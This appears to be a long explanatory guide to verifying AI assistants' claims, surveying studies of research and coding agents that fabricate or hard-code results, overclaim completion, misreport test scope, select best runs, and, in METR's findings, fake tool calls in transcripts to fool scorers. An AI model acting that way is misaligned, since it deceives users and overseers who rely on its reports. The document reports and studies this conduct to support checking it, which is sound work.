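The success rate simulated around 0.85 was classed as experiment fabrication. A paper by FARS, an automated research system released in 2026, was classed as result fabrication. It reported an effect of about 10 percentage points, but the results file contained 2.2 for that setting, and no result file supported the larger value. A reader could find this error by checking the number against the results files, without inspecting the evaluation code. The same is true of most result fabrications, since 85.9% of them conflicted with stored logs or other saved files.

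Six experts tested FabScore by checking its fabrication verdicts for 30 of the papers. With Claude Code as the coding agent, FabScore's *precision*, the share of its fabrication verdicts that the experts confirmed, was 98.6% (142 of 144). The experts agreed with the kind of fabrication FabScore assigned in only 83.8% of the confirmed cases, so the counts for the three kinds are less reliable than the total.

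The researchers did not measure *recall*, the share of real cases that a checker finds, because someone would have had to find every mismatch by hand. But their other results suggest that the Claude Code version's recall was low. On the same 30 papers, FabScore with Codex produced 337 fabrication verdicts, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. Unless the two agents extracted very different claims, the Claude Code version missed at least 128 of those 270, so its recall was at most about 53%. The Claude Code version examined all 144 papers, so the true share of mismatched claims may be well above 21.2%.

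The results also varied greatly by source:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabrication verdicts | Could not be settled | Papers with at least one fabrication verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
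| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

Chen, Xiong and colleagues built MLR-Agent for MLR-Bench. It is simpler than FARS and starts without existing code, whereas AI Scientist edits a working template and uses fixed datasets. FARS is also newer, so its low rate could come from better models, a better design or both.

The accepted conference papers did better than the rejected ones, but by much less than the table suggests, because FabScore could not settle over two thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it did settle, it gave a fabrication verdict to 37% in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

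Reviews by AI systems were a poor substitute for inspecting the code. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims from Agents4Science papers as fabricated, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%), according to an LLM judge. The reviewers noticed about half of the data fabrications but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined the 49 reviews that had raised a concern and found that 63.3% relied on contradictions within the paper and only 4.1% on a mismatch with the code.

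### Real scores from the wrong experiment

A program can calculate every score correctly and still run a different experiment from the one in the summary. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied this problem by having an AI system reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. The system, ABE-Ralph, starts from a file that lists the data, baselines, metrics and essential components of the original experiment. In 17 of the 30 runs, they found at least one of these faults:

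| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required versions of an image generator |
| Undisclosed change to the procedure | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a text summarizer from scratch |
| Essential part missing or replaced | 5 | The agent tested a language model on different tasks from those in the paper |
| Conclusion reversed by a small-scale test | 4 | An image classifier lost to older methods because it had too little training |
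| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 | The agent wrote "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

In one case, none of the nine runs on a set of movement-control tasks finished, but the report claimed success on such tasks. The agent had based the claim on a score from CartPole, a simpler balancing game. That score could have passed all six checks above, because the program did measure it. To find this sort of error, a reader has to compare the task, training procedure and components in the code with those in the summary.

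Another case involved a system that searches for documents and then generates an answer from them. Yu and colleagues report that the answer generator failed and the agent replaced it with a text lookup that achieved the expected scores without any training. In their appendix, they write instead that the document search failed, so it is unclear exactly what happened.

They also tested which of ABE-Ralph's checks mattered. Its average quality score was 44.2 out of 100. Removing the comparison of numbers with the original paper lowered this by 0.7 points, removing the check for essential components by 1.6, and removing an LLM's review of the experiment's logic by 5.5. This fits the idea that plausible numbers are a weak safeguard, although the researchers designed the scoring themselves and removed the checks by changing the agent's instructions.

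Not all 17 runs should count as false measurements. A result saved as "acc" may be accurate, and an unfinished experiment is a problem mainly if the summary omits that fact. The program sorted the faults partly by searching for words such as "oracle" and "substituted", so the counts are approximate.

### The low count in Into the Unknown

FabScore classified 21.2% of claims as fabricated, and MLR-Bench found synthesized or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. These findings seem to conflict with Into the Unknown, where agents failed the criterion on hard-coded values only 1% of the time.

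Part of the difference comes from definitions, since FabScore's "experiment fabrication" includes any clear conflict between the paper's procedure and the code. Into the Unknown would count most of these conflicts under its criterion that the paper matches the code, which agents failed 52% of the time. Such mismatches are therefore common in both studies.

But definitions cannot explain everything. According to an LLM judge, 44.6% of FabScore's experiment fabrications involved simulated or hard-coded values, which is about 520 claims, or 7.5% of the total. The 7.5% is still hard to compare with the 1%, because one script that fakes values can produce dozens of false claims in a single paper, whereas Into the Unknown applied its criterion to the paper as a whole.

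The agents also differed. Most of the FabScore papers came from 2024 and 2025, while Into the Unknown tested models that were among the best available in August 2026. The two papers with hard-coded results came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. FARS, the only 2026 system in the FabScore sample, also had a very low rate.

The 1% may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Lee and colleagues gave their agents powerful computers and the original code and data. If assistants invent results mainly when an experiment fails, these conditions would have removed many occasions to invent them. No study has tested this by comparing the same agents under good and bad working conditions. Until one does, the 1% is weak reassurance for a user whose assistant had missing data or a short time limit.

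### Bugs that count as fabrication

Chen, Zhao and colleagues define "fabrication" as a discrepancy between the paper and what the code does or produces, which is broader than the usual sense of making something up. They instruct the coding agent to label an error in a statistical formula, or a default folder setting that mixes different runs together, as "experiment fabrication".

Suppose the email evaluation program removes extra spaces from the predicted topics but not from the correct ones. It would count "billing" as wrong whenever the correct answer was stored as "billing" followed by a space. The reported accuracy would be too low, and the code would not calculate it as the paper describes. FabScore could reasonably classify this experiment as fabrication, but most people would call it a bug.

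Among the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 24.0% involved an incorrect formula or metric, 18.8% involved steps that did not follow the paper's description, and 3.5% involved other bugs. Most of the 206 result fabrications were conflicts with saved results, which could be copying errors or what Alfaqeeh and colleagues call a wrong source. Together, these groups make up nearly half of all the fabrication verdicts. The mismatch alone does not show whether any of them were deliberate.

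The broad definition is useful because FabScore does not have to infer what an AI system intended. But the cause affects what to do next. If the program has a bug, the user can fix it and rerun it. If the assistant typed in the score, there is no measurement to correct, and every other number from the same program needs checking.

A hard-coded value can be an innocent mistake. A programmer may use 0.74 as a placeholder while testing whether the program saves files correctly, then forget to replace it. It is therefore better to report "the script sets the accuracy to 0.74 and never evaluates the classifier" than to say the assistant fabricated a result. The more precise statement is easier to verify and shows the user what to fix.

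## Checking claims that the work succeeded

Many claims in a summary, such as "done", "fixed" or "all tests pass", contain no number for the reader to look up in the results files. The assistant has usually run some command before writing such a claim, but it rarely says which one or how much the command covered.

In the email example, the third run of the new method crashed. Suppose that a batch of very long emails had used up the computer's memory, and the user asks the assistant to repair the program. The assistant replies:

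```
Fixed the memory crash. All tests pass. Done.
```

### Five questions about the evidence

The transcript contains one test command from the repair:

```
pytest tests/test_loader.py | tail -n 1
```

The program pytest runs a project's automatic tests, and `tail -n 1` keeps only the last line of its output. That line was "12 passed in 0.84s". The reader can put five questions to "all tests pass":

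| Question | Answer in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Which command showed it? | pytest, on the file that tests how the program loads emails |
| With what exit status? | 0, but from `tail` |
| On which version? | The code before the assistant's last edit |
| Over what scope? | 12 of the project's 85 tests, none of which trains a classifier |
| Did the output shown include the errors? | Yes, because pytest counts failures in its last line |

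The *exit status* is a number that a command returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success, and pytest returns 1 if a test fails. But when a user chains two commands, the shell normally returns the status of the last one. The 0 here came from `tail`, which would have returned 0 even if all twelve tests had failed. This was harmless here because the last line of pytest's output would have shown any failures.

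The tests don't show that the crash is fixed. The assistant changed the loading code again after running them, so they checked an earlier version. They also covered only the loading of emails, whereas the crash happened during training. The best evidence for "fixed" is that the command that failed before now succeeds, so the assistant should have repeated the third run with the same seed. A different seed would change the order of the emails and might never put so many long ones in one batch.

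An accurate summary would show the user which checks remain: "I changed the loader to shorten very long emails. The 12 loader tests passed before my last edit, but I have not rerun them since. I also have not run the other 73 tests or repeated the run that crashed."

The forum post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar procedure for an LLM judge, and some of its rules are also useful to human readers. A claim that tests pass is unsupported if the transcript contains no test command, even if nothing there contradicts the claim. A caveat counts only if it states the specific gap. "Let me know if you hit issues" does not tell the user that the assistant never ran the tests. A background job ending with status 0 does not show that the assistant read its output.

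In one of the post's examples, an assistant added a link to a website's sidebar, deployed the change and listed the link under "Verified working". It had not seen the sidebar, because the page required a login. The post treats this as a borderline and minor case because the assistant had good reason to expect the link to be there and the user could check in seconds. In another example, the assistant reported that 256 tests had passed and that it had left out 8 integration tests. Both figures matched the output, and the user could see from the second what the check had not covered.

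A user can also ask the assistant to answer the five questions. The answers make its claims easier to check, but the answers themselves need checking against the transcript, since an assistant can misreport the scope of its work even when asked about it.

### Tests, filters and health checks that were real

In the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, the assistant had often done real work and run real checks. One assistant, asked to update a pull request, merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the project's online repository and reported "Done." But the pull request came from a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the repository, and the assistant had pushed to a new branch in the main one. The tests showed that the merged code worked, but they did not check whether it had been pushed to the right place.

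The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The assistant then tried another branch name in the wrong repository before it found the fork and pushed the changes there. This time it checked the pull request itself and confirmed that it pointed to the right commit, which it should have done before first reporting "Done".

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) distinguishes between observing an event and confirming that it had a lasting outcome. Database systems enforce this distinction by treating a transaction as complete only after writing a record of it to permanent storage. When a user asks for a pull request to be updated, a successful push is an event, and the updated pull request is the outcome.

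The assistant that reported "All clean" had filtered Biome's output in a way that would have hidden any error message. The exit status might not have helped either, because a filter at the end of a pipeline returns its own status, not Biome's. The same report included this unsupported claim alongside sound ones that the build and localization checks had passed. A reader can check the "All clean" claim by running Biome again without the filter.

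The assistant reported "deployed and healthy" without confirming that the health result applied to the version with the fix. The commit was listed in the health result, so comparing it with the commit containing the fix would have taken a few seconds. This check matters most for software already in use, where someone may close an incident or skip a security check because of the assistant's report.

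### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such claims on a larger scale in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using 20,574 sessions with coding assistants from 1,639 repositories. An LLM searched each session for problems that the developer had corrected or complained about. A second pass removed almost half of the results because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

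The assistant had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the problem episodes, or about 3,640 of them. Only ignored instructions and misread requests were more common. At most 18% of the sessions can have contained such a misreport, and the share is probably lower because a single session can contain several.

These figures leave out every false claim that the developer missed or corrected without saying so. In 91.49% of the few episodes with a visible resolution, the assistant fixed the problem only after the developer objected. It fixed the problem without an objection in 2.99%.

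Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of problems per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not mean that assistants made more false claims. The growth may also come partly from a shift toward command-line assistants, where self-reporting problems were more common (26.66% of episodes) than in assistants built into code editors (20.36%). Most of the command-line sessions came from later months. Within each type of assistant, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

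### Eleven ways to misreport work

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these self-reporting problems, all from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding assistants. They kept the cases in which the user challenged a claim and the assistant then admitted it was wrong or unsupported, which left 395 claims from 297 cases. They compared each claim with the records of the work and could identify the exact fault in 339.

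The comparison was necessary because an admission of error is weak evidence on its own. A sycophantic assistant may give up a correct claim when the user objects.

They sorted the 339 claims into four categories. A few claims belong to more than one, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls still lacked the requested dropdown |
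| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", based on filtered output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an app played no sound, stated as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on an older version |

The categories have eleven subtypes, three of which fall under overstated success. In the largest of the three, with 110 claims, part of the required work was missing. In another, with 71 claims, the software did not work under a condition that the assistant had promised to handle. For example, an assistant raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

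In the remaining subtype, with 56 claims, the assistant treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One assistant added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The code ran but skipped every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The answer to the question "which command showed that the tables existed?" is that none did.

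Misreported quantities, such as the wrong count of pending tasks, made up only 11 of the 339 claims (3.2%). This is weak evidence that the numbers in research summaries are reliable, because these users mostly wanted working software and the reports probably contained few measurements. Wrong accuracy figures are also harder to notice than broken software, because they don't cause error messages.

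### From admitted cases to a prevalence

The admitted cases show what false claims look like but not how common they are. Yang and colleagues selected only cases that contain a suspect claim, so there are no correct reports to compare them with. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reports contain a false claim, users challenge 100 of those 300, and the assistants admit 60. There could also be 60 admissions if 900 reports contained a false claim but users were less attentive.

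Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where possible. They removed reports that did not describe work or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the tool outputs, and another checked the result. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

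Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim:

| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| None found | 273 |
| One | 62 |
| Two | 43 |
| Three or more | 57 |

Of the 162 affected reports, 100 had more than one false claim, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report. The true share of affected reports could be higher than 37%, because the researchers counted a report as unaffected when the records could not settle a doubtful claim, but many of the false claims may have been trivial. The sample also comes from developers who agreed to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues do not present the figure as an estimate for all of SWE-chat or for coding assistants in general.

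*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a much stricter definition and reports a much lower figure, with severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was blatant, such as an invented test result. An LLM judge made the decisions, and a second model then argued against each severe verdict to remove false alarms. The 1.8% is more relevant to users who mainly fear serious deception, while the 37% is more relevant to those who want every sentence to be accurate.

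False claims take time to deal with even when users catch them. In the admitted cases, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages after the report, and the assistant spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running commands. The medians were lower (3 messages and 5.6 minutes) because a few cases took very long. These times don't include the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages about these problems, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the broken software probably annoyed some of them as much as the report did.

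### OverclaimBench

In real sessions, researchers often cannot reconstruct everything an assistant did. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving assistants a task in which completeness is easy to measure. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an assistant to review a collection of files and write a one-page report, including how it decided what to review. It has five scenarios:

| Scenario | Files |
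|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 |
| Decision on whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 |
| Planning a software team's next block of work | 519 |

A program reads the transcript and applies a generous rule, counting a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. The assistant also had enough room for the work, because the largest collection would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models tested.

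Twelve models made 1,140 reviews and left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of them. An LLM judge then sorted these 774 incomplete reviews by how the model had described them. In 52.8%, the model explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5%, it made no such claim but did not mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%. When the judge repeated the sorting eight times, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the reviews.

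The models differed in how they misled the reader:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
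| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini's figures come from only two scenarios because it refused the other three. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but two thirds of its incomplete reviews did not mention the gap. A reader who looked only for false sentences would greatly overestimate Grok's honesty.

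Some reviews gave a false impression of how much the assistant had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but claimed to have read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the release check but described its review as covering all of them, "not a sample". GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136. An assistant can list and compile a file without reading it. Verbs such as "evaluated" and "cross-checked" were similarly ambiguous.

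Other reviews show what an adequate admission of incomplete checking looks like. In one, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap. A user can then assign the unread proofs to someone else.

### The defects behind false claims of completeness

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a disabled alarm. Assistants that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for assistants that opened every file.

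The extra misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Assistants reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. Those that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was unfinished, whereas a false claim removes the user's reason to look further.

The 32.4% is also a reason for caution about claims of completeness that are true. In 17.8% of the reviews in which the assistant opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Sometimes it read the lines containing the defect and still missed it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some of its reports the model restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. They suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of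 checking the one it was given.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. The researchers developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus on them, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. A review of five short files should produce far fewer false claims.

### What changes when the assistant delegates

A natural remedy is to divide a large review among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 reviews by six models, half of which had to use subagents while the other half were not allowed to:

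| | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

In Smyth and colleagues' study, misleading reports were less common when models used subagents. About 276 of the 600 reviews without subagents (46%) were incomplete and misleading, compared with about 183 of the 600 with them (31%). The number fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 5, for which it rose from 45 to 48. The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. This is true of the incomplete reviews, but a user cares about the chance of receiving a misleading report at all.

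It is reasonable to ask for subagents on a large review because they give better coverage. The user should still check the list of opened files, because a delegated review that misses something very rarely includes a warning.

### Whether the assistant knows that its claim is false

OverclaimBench does not answer this question, because its definition of overclaiming leaves out intent.

Some of its results are still relevant because they show that the models sometimes described their coverage accurately, as Claude Opus 5 did with the 74 proofs. These false claims therefore do not come from a general inability to report coverage. But a model that can count the files it opened may not have done so before claiming to have read them all. It may have written that claim because a thorough review usually ends with one.

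A model's working notes may reveal very little, as a case in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows. An assistant had to ask a user sixteen questions about a planned feature and save the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer every time. After each empty answer, the assistant wrote in its notes that the user had chosen a particular option, and it then saved a list of decisions the user had never made.

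When the user asked where the answers had come from, the assistant wrote that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions". It wrote this only after the user objected, and its earlier notes contain the invented choices without any sign of doubt, so the admission may not show what it believed at the time. The post classifies the case as severe anyway, because an empty answer gave the assistant no basis for sixteen specific choices. This rule is sensible for someone checking a report because it depends on what the assistant had seen, not on what it believed.

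### Claims of success after a failed task

OverclaimBench measures what an assistant did, but some other benchmarks can measure whether the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses two of them: tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. In both, a program can check at the end whether the agent made the right changes to the simulated system. Advani calls it a *false success* when the agent claims to have completed a task but this check shows that it has not.

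The rate depended heavily on the setting. In the tau2-bench tasks where only the agent could act on the system, 45–48% of the failures were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act. This is probably because the customer could try the phone and tell the agent it still didn't work, though Advani's comparison does not isolate this cause. Among AppWorld runs in which a coding agent explicitly stated whether it had succeeded, the rate was 75.8%.

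Advani also tested whether LLM judges could detect false successes, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench with any of five ways of instructing them, even when given the full task description. On AppWorld, the judges reached only 0.54. They relied on confident closing language in tau2-bench and on roughly how much the agent had done in AppWorld, instead of checking whether the system had changed.

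A simple program that compares how often certain words appear did better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When it flagged the same share of runs as the best judge, it found four to eight times as many false successes. Advani recommends such programs only for deciding which runs to inspect, and someone has to adjust them to each kind of task. For an individual reader, the result is mainly a reason to check the system itself, as the customer with the phone could, rather than paste a summary into another chatbot and ask whether the work succeeded.

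### What AI companies and METR report

Developers now check whether their own models falsely claim success. They publish the results in *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and known problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards use different methods. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic (records of the model at work).

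METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that agents cheated more on the hardest tasks it gave them. It also documented cases in which agents invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. This fits the results of OverclaimBench, where claiming to have read 240 proofs took much less effort than reading them.

Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from these documents. Rates would be hard to compare anyway, because a test can use tasks that are likely to produce false claims, while records of normal use include many easy tasks.

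After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI also tried to correct the problem by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. OpenAI reports that this reduced the false claims. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. This does not show that the training failed, because long, tedious reviews differ from the impossible tasks used in training, and nobody has tested the same models without that training.

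All of these checks depend on an accurate transcript. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and had tried out ways to alter them. Such tampering is probably rare in ordinary work, but for an important claim, repeating the command is safer than relying on a record the assistant could have changed.

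## Checking what the summary concludes from the results

Every figure in a summary can be right while the conclusion is too favourable. Suppose the assistant in the email example compares one run of each method and writes:

```
The new method improves accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%.
```

Both figures can be traced to `baseline_seed1` and `new_seed1`, and the evaluation program measured them. The word "improves" is doubtful because it is a claim about the user's future emails, and the evidence is one test on 500 old ones.

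### Whether 15 more correct emails are an improvement

The new method sorted 371 of the 500 test emails correctly and the baseline sorted 356, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. Another 500 emails would have given slightly different scores. The *standard error* estimates how much the difference would vary from one test set to the next:

```
sqrt(0.742 × 0.258 / 500 + 0.712 × 0.288 / 500) = 0.028
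```

A *95% confidence interval* is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors (5.5 points) on either side of the result, from −2.5 to +8.5 points. The new method could be somewhat worse than the baseline or much better, so "improves accuracy" is too strong. The assistant could have written, "In one run of each method, the new method sorted 15 more of the 500 test emails correctly, which is too few to show that it is better."

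This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, as if each method had sorted its own 500 emails. In fact both sorted the same ones. If the program saved every prediction, the reader can count the emails that only one method got right and calculate a better interval:

| Only the new method right | Only the baseline right | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | +1.1 to +4.9 points |
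| 90 | 75 | −2.0 to +8.0 points |

Both rows fit totals of 371 and 356, but only the first gives good evidence that this trained classifier beats the other. A reader with only the two accuracies cannot tell which row applies.

None of these intervals accounts for luck in training. The new method's second run scored 72.8%, only 0.8 points above the baseline's best run at 72.0%. Reducing the effect of that luck would take more seeds, not more test emails. More test emails would reduce the effect of luck in which emails are in the test set, but the set would need about 1,700 emails before the independent calculation gave an interval that excluded zero for a measured difference of 3.0 points.

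### What each outcome would mean

It is easier to choose fair wording before the results arrive. The user can write a short note before the first run:

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new method wins with all three seeds, and the interval excludes zero | It improves accuracy on emails like these |
| It wins on average, but one seed disagrees or the interval includes zero | No clear difference yet, so test more emails |
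| It loses on average | No evidence of improvement, so keep the baseline |
| A run crashes | Repeat it with the same seed before concluding anything |

Without such a note, an assistant that sees the new method lose by one point can call the two methods "comparable" and praise the new one for its speed. Saving the note in Git lets the reader compare it with the summary.

Some models state their predictions in advance far more often than others. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 119 runs by research agents. An LLM extracted the agents' hypotheses and experiments, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in the record. On tasks where the agent had ten hours to improve a small language model, GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its propositions no later than the first experiment that tested them, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5 and 3% for Claude Fable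 5. Part of this gap may come from the records, because an agent can form a hypothesis without writing it down, but a user cannot check results against a prediction that was never recorded.

An assistant may have good reason to abandon the plan, which is fine if the summary makes the change clear. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system of six agents that wrote a paper about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The agents first tested whether inconsistent answers reveal such prompts. When this method failed, they investigated why, and their paper presented the failure as its main finding.

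### Runs that the summary leaves out

Choosing the best of several near-identical runs can produce an apparent gain without any real improvement. The three baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, the best of ten baseline runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the true mean, and the best of twenty about 1.5 points. An assistant could change an irrelevant setting, run the baseline ten times and report the best score as an improvement, so the reader needs the list of all runs compiled from the run records.

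Agents have done something close to this in InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

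Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents trained many near-identical models and knowingly submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Little of the claimed improvement remained after correcting for selection that broke the task's rules. Selecting separately for each dataset is especially misleading because the best scores may come from different runs, in which case no single model achieved them all. InnovationEval has so far used only one human technique for comparison, so it can't show how common the practice is.

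Agents can also mistake luck for progress while they work. Shi and colleagues compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results in two settings: a "speedrun", where agents try to train a small language model faster, and Chip-Bench, where they improve hardware designs. An experiment counted as a real improvement if it beat the best earlier result in the same run:

| The agent's verdict | Real improvements, speedrun | Real improvements, Chip-Bench |
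|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

On Chip-Bench, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it did not comment on. This definition of improvement is strict, since an agent may have meant only that a result beat the original baseline. On the speedrun, however, random variation was a clear source of error, because repeating the same settings changed the result by more than most new settings did. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) extended an improvement that was not real. Running the baseline several times before trying anything new would show how large a gain must be to deserve attention.

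Sometimes the selection is part of the system's design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that write research papers, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it before. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates had the same ranking on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the other data had the worst test score, and had each system choose a candidate again. Each figure below comes from 200 choices:

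| System | Candidate chosen | With original test scores | With reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

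AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time, apparently because of its test score. Moving away from the top candidate is partly defensible, since a careful researcher might also hesitate over one that did well in validation and badly on the test. But a test score used to choose a candidate is no longer a fair estimate of its performance, so developers should hide the test scores until the choice is final.

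The choice of datasets can also make a method look better than it is. When Luo and colleagues told AI Scientist v2 the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four on the list, whatever they were. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the more favourable metric. A reader should still ask which datasets, metrics and runs were available.

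### What an auditor can detect without the logs

Selective reporting is hard to see in a finished paper because the omitted runs don't appear in it. Luo and colleagues measured this using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM auditor. They gave it 200 projects for each of four problems: poorly chosen datasets, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and selective reporting. Half of the projects in each set had the problem.

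| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four problems | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Selective reporting: real cases detected | 32% | 67% |
| Selective reporting: false alarms among sound projects | 25% | 27% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but its warnings were still unreliable. If 20 of 100 papers reported their runs selectively, then at these rates the auditor would flag about 13 of those 20 and about 22 of the 80 sound papers, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A person has to check each one against the list of runs.

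The researchers planted some of the problems, and planted problems may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers also did not test human reviewers, who might do better than the auditor with either set of materials.

### Each verb beside its figure

The next check is to copy each claim from the summary into a table, beside the figures it is based on. Suppose the assistant had continued, "This confirms that the method is robust to the choice of seed and handles long emails better."

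| Wording | Evidence in the records | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "improves accuracy" | 371 against 356 correct out of 500 | "scored higher in this comparison" |
| "robust to the choice of seed" | 74.2% and 72.8%, and one crashed run | "scored 74.2% and 72.8% in the two finished runs" |
| "handles long emails better" | No accuracy by email length | Leave out, or measure it |
| "confirms" | No prediction from before the runs | "suggests", at most |

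The claim about long emails is the worst of these, because a batch of long emails had crashed the new method's third run.

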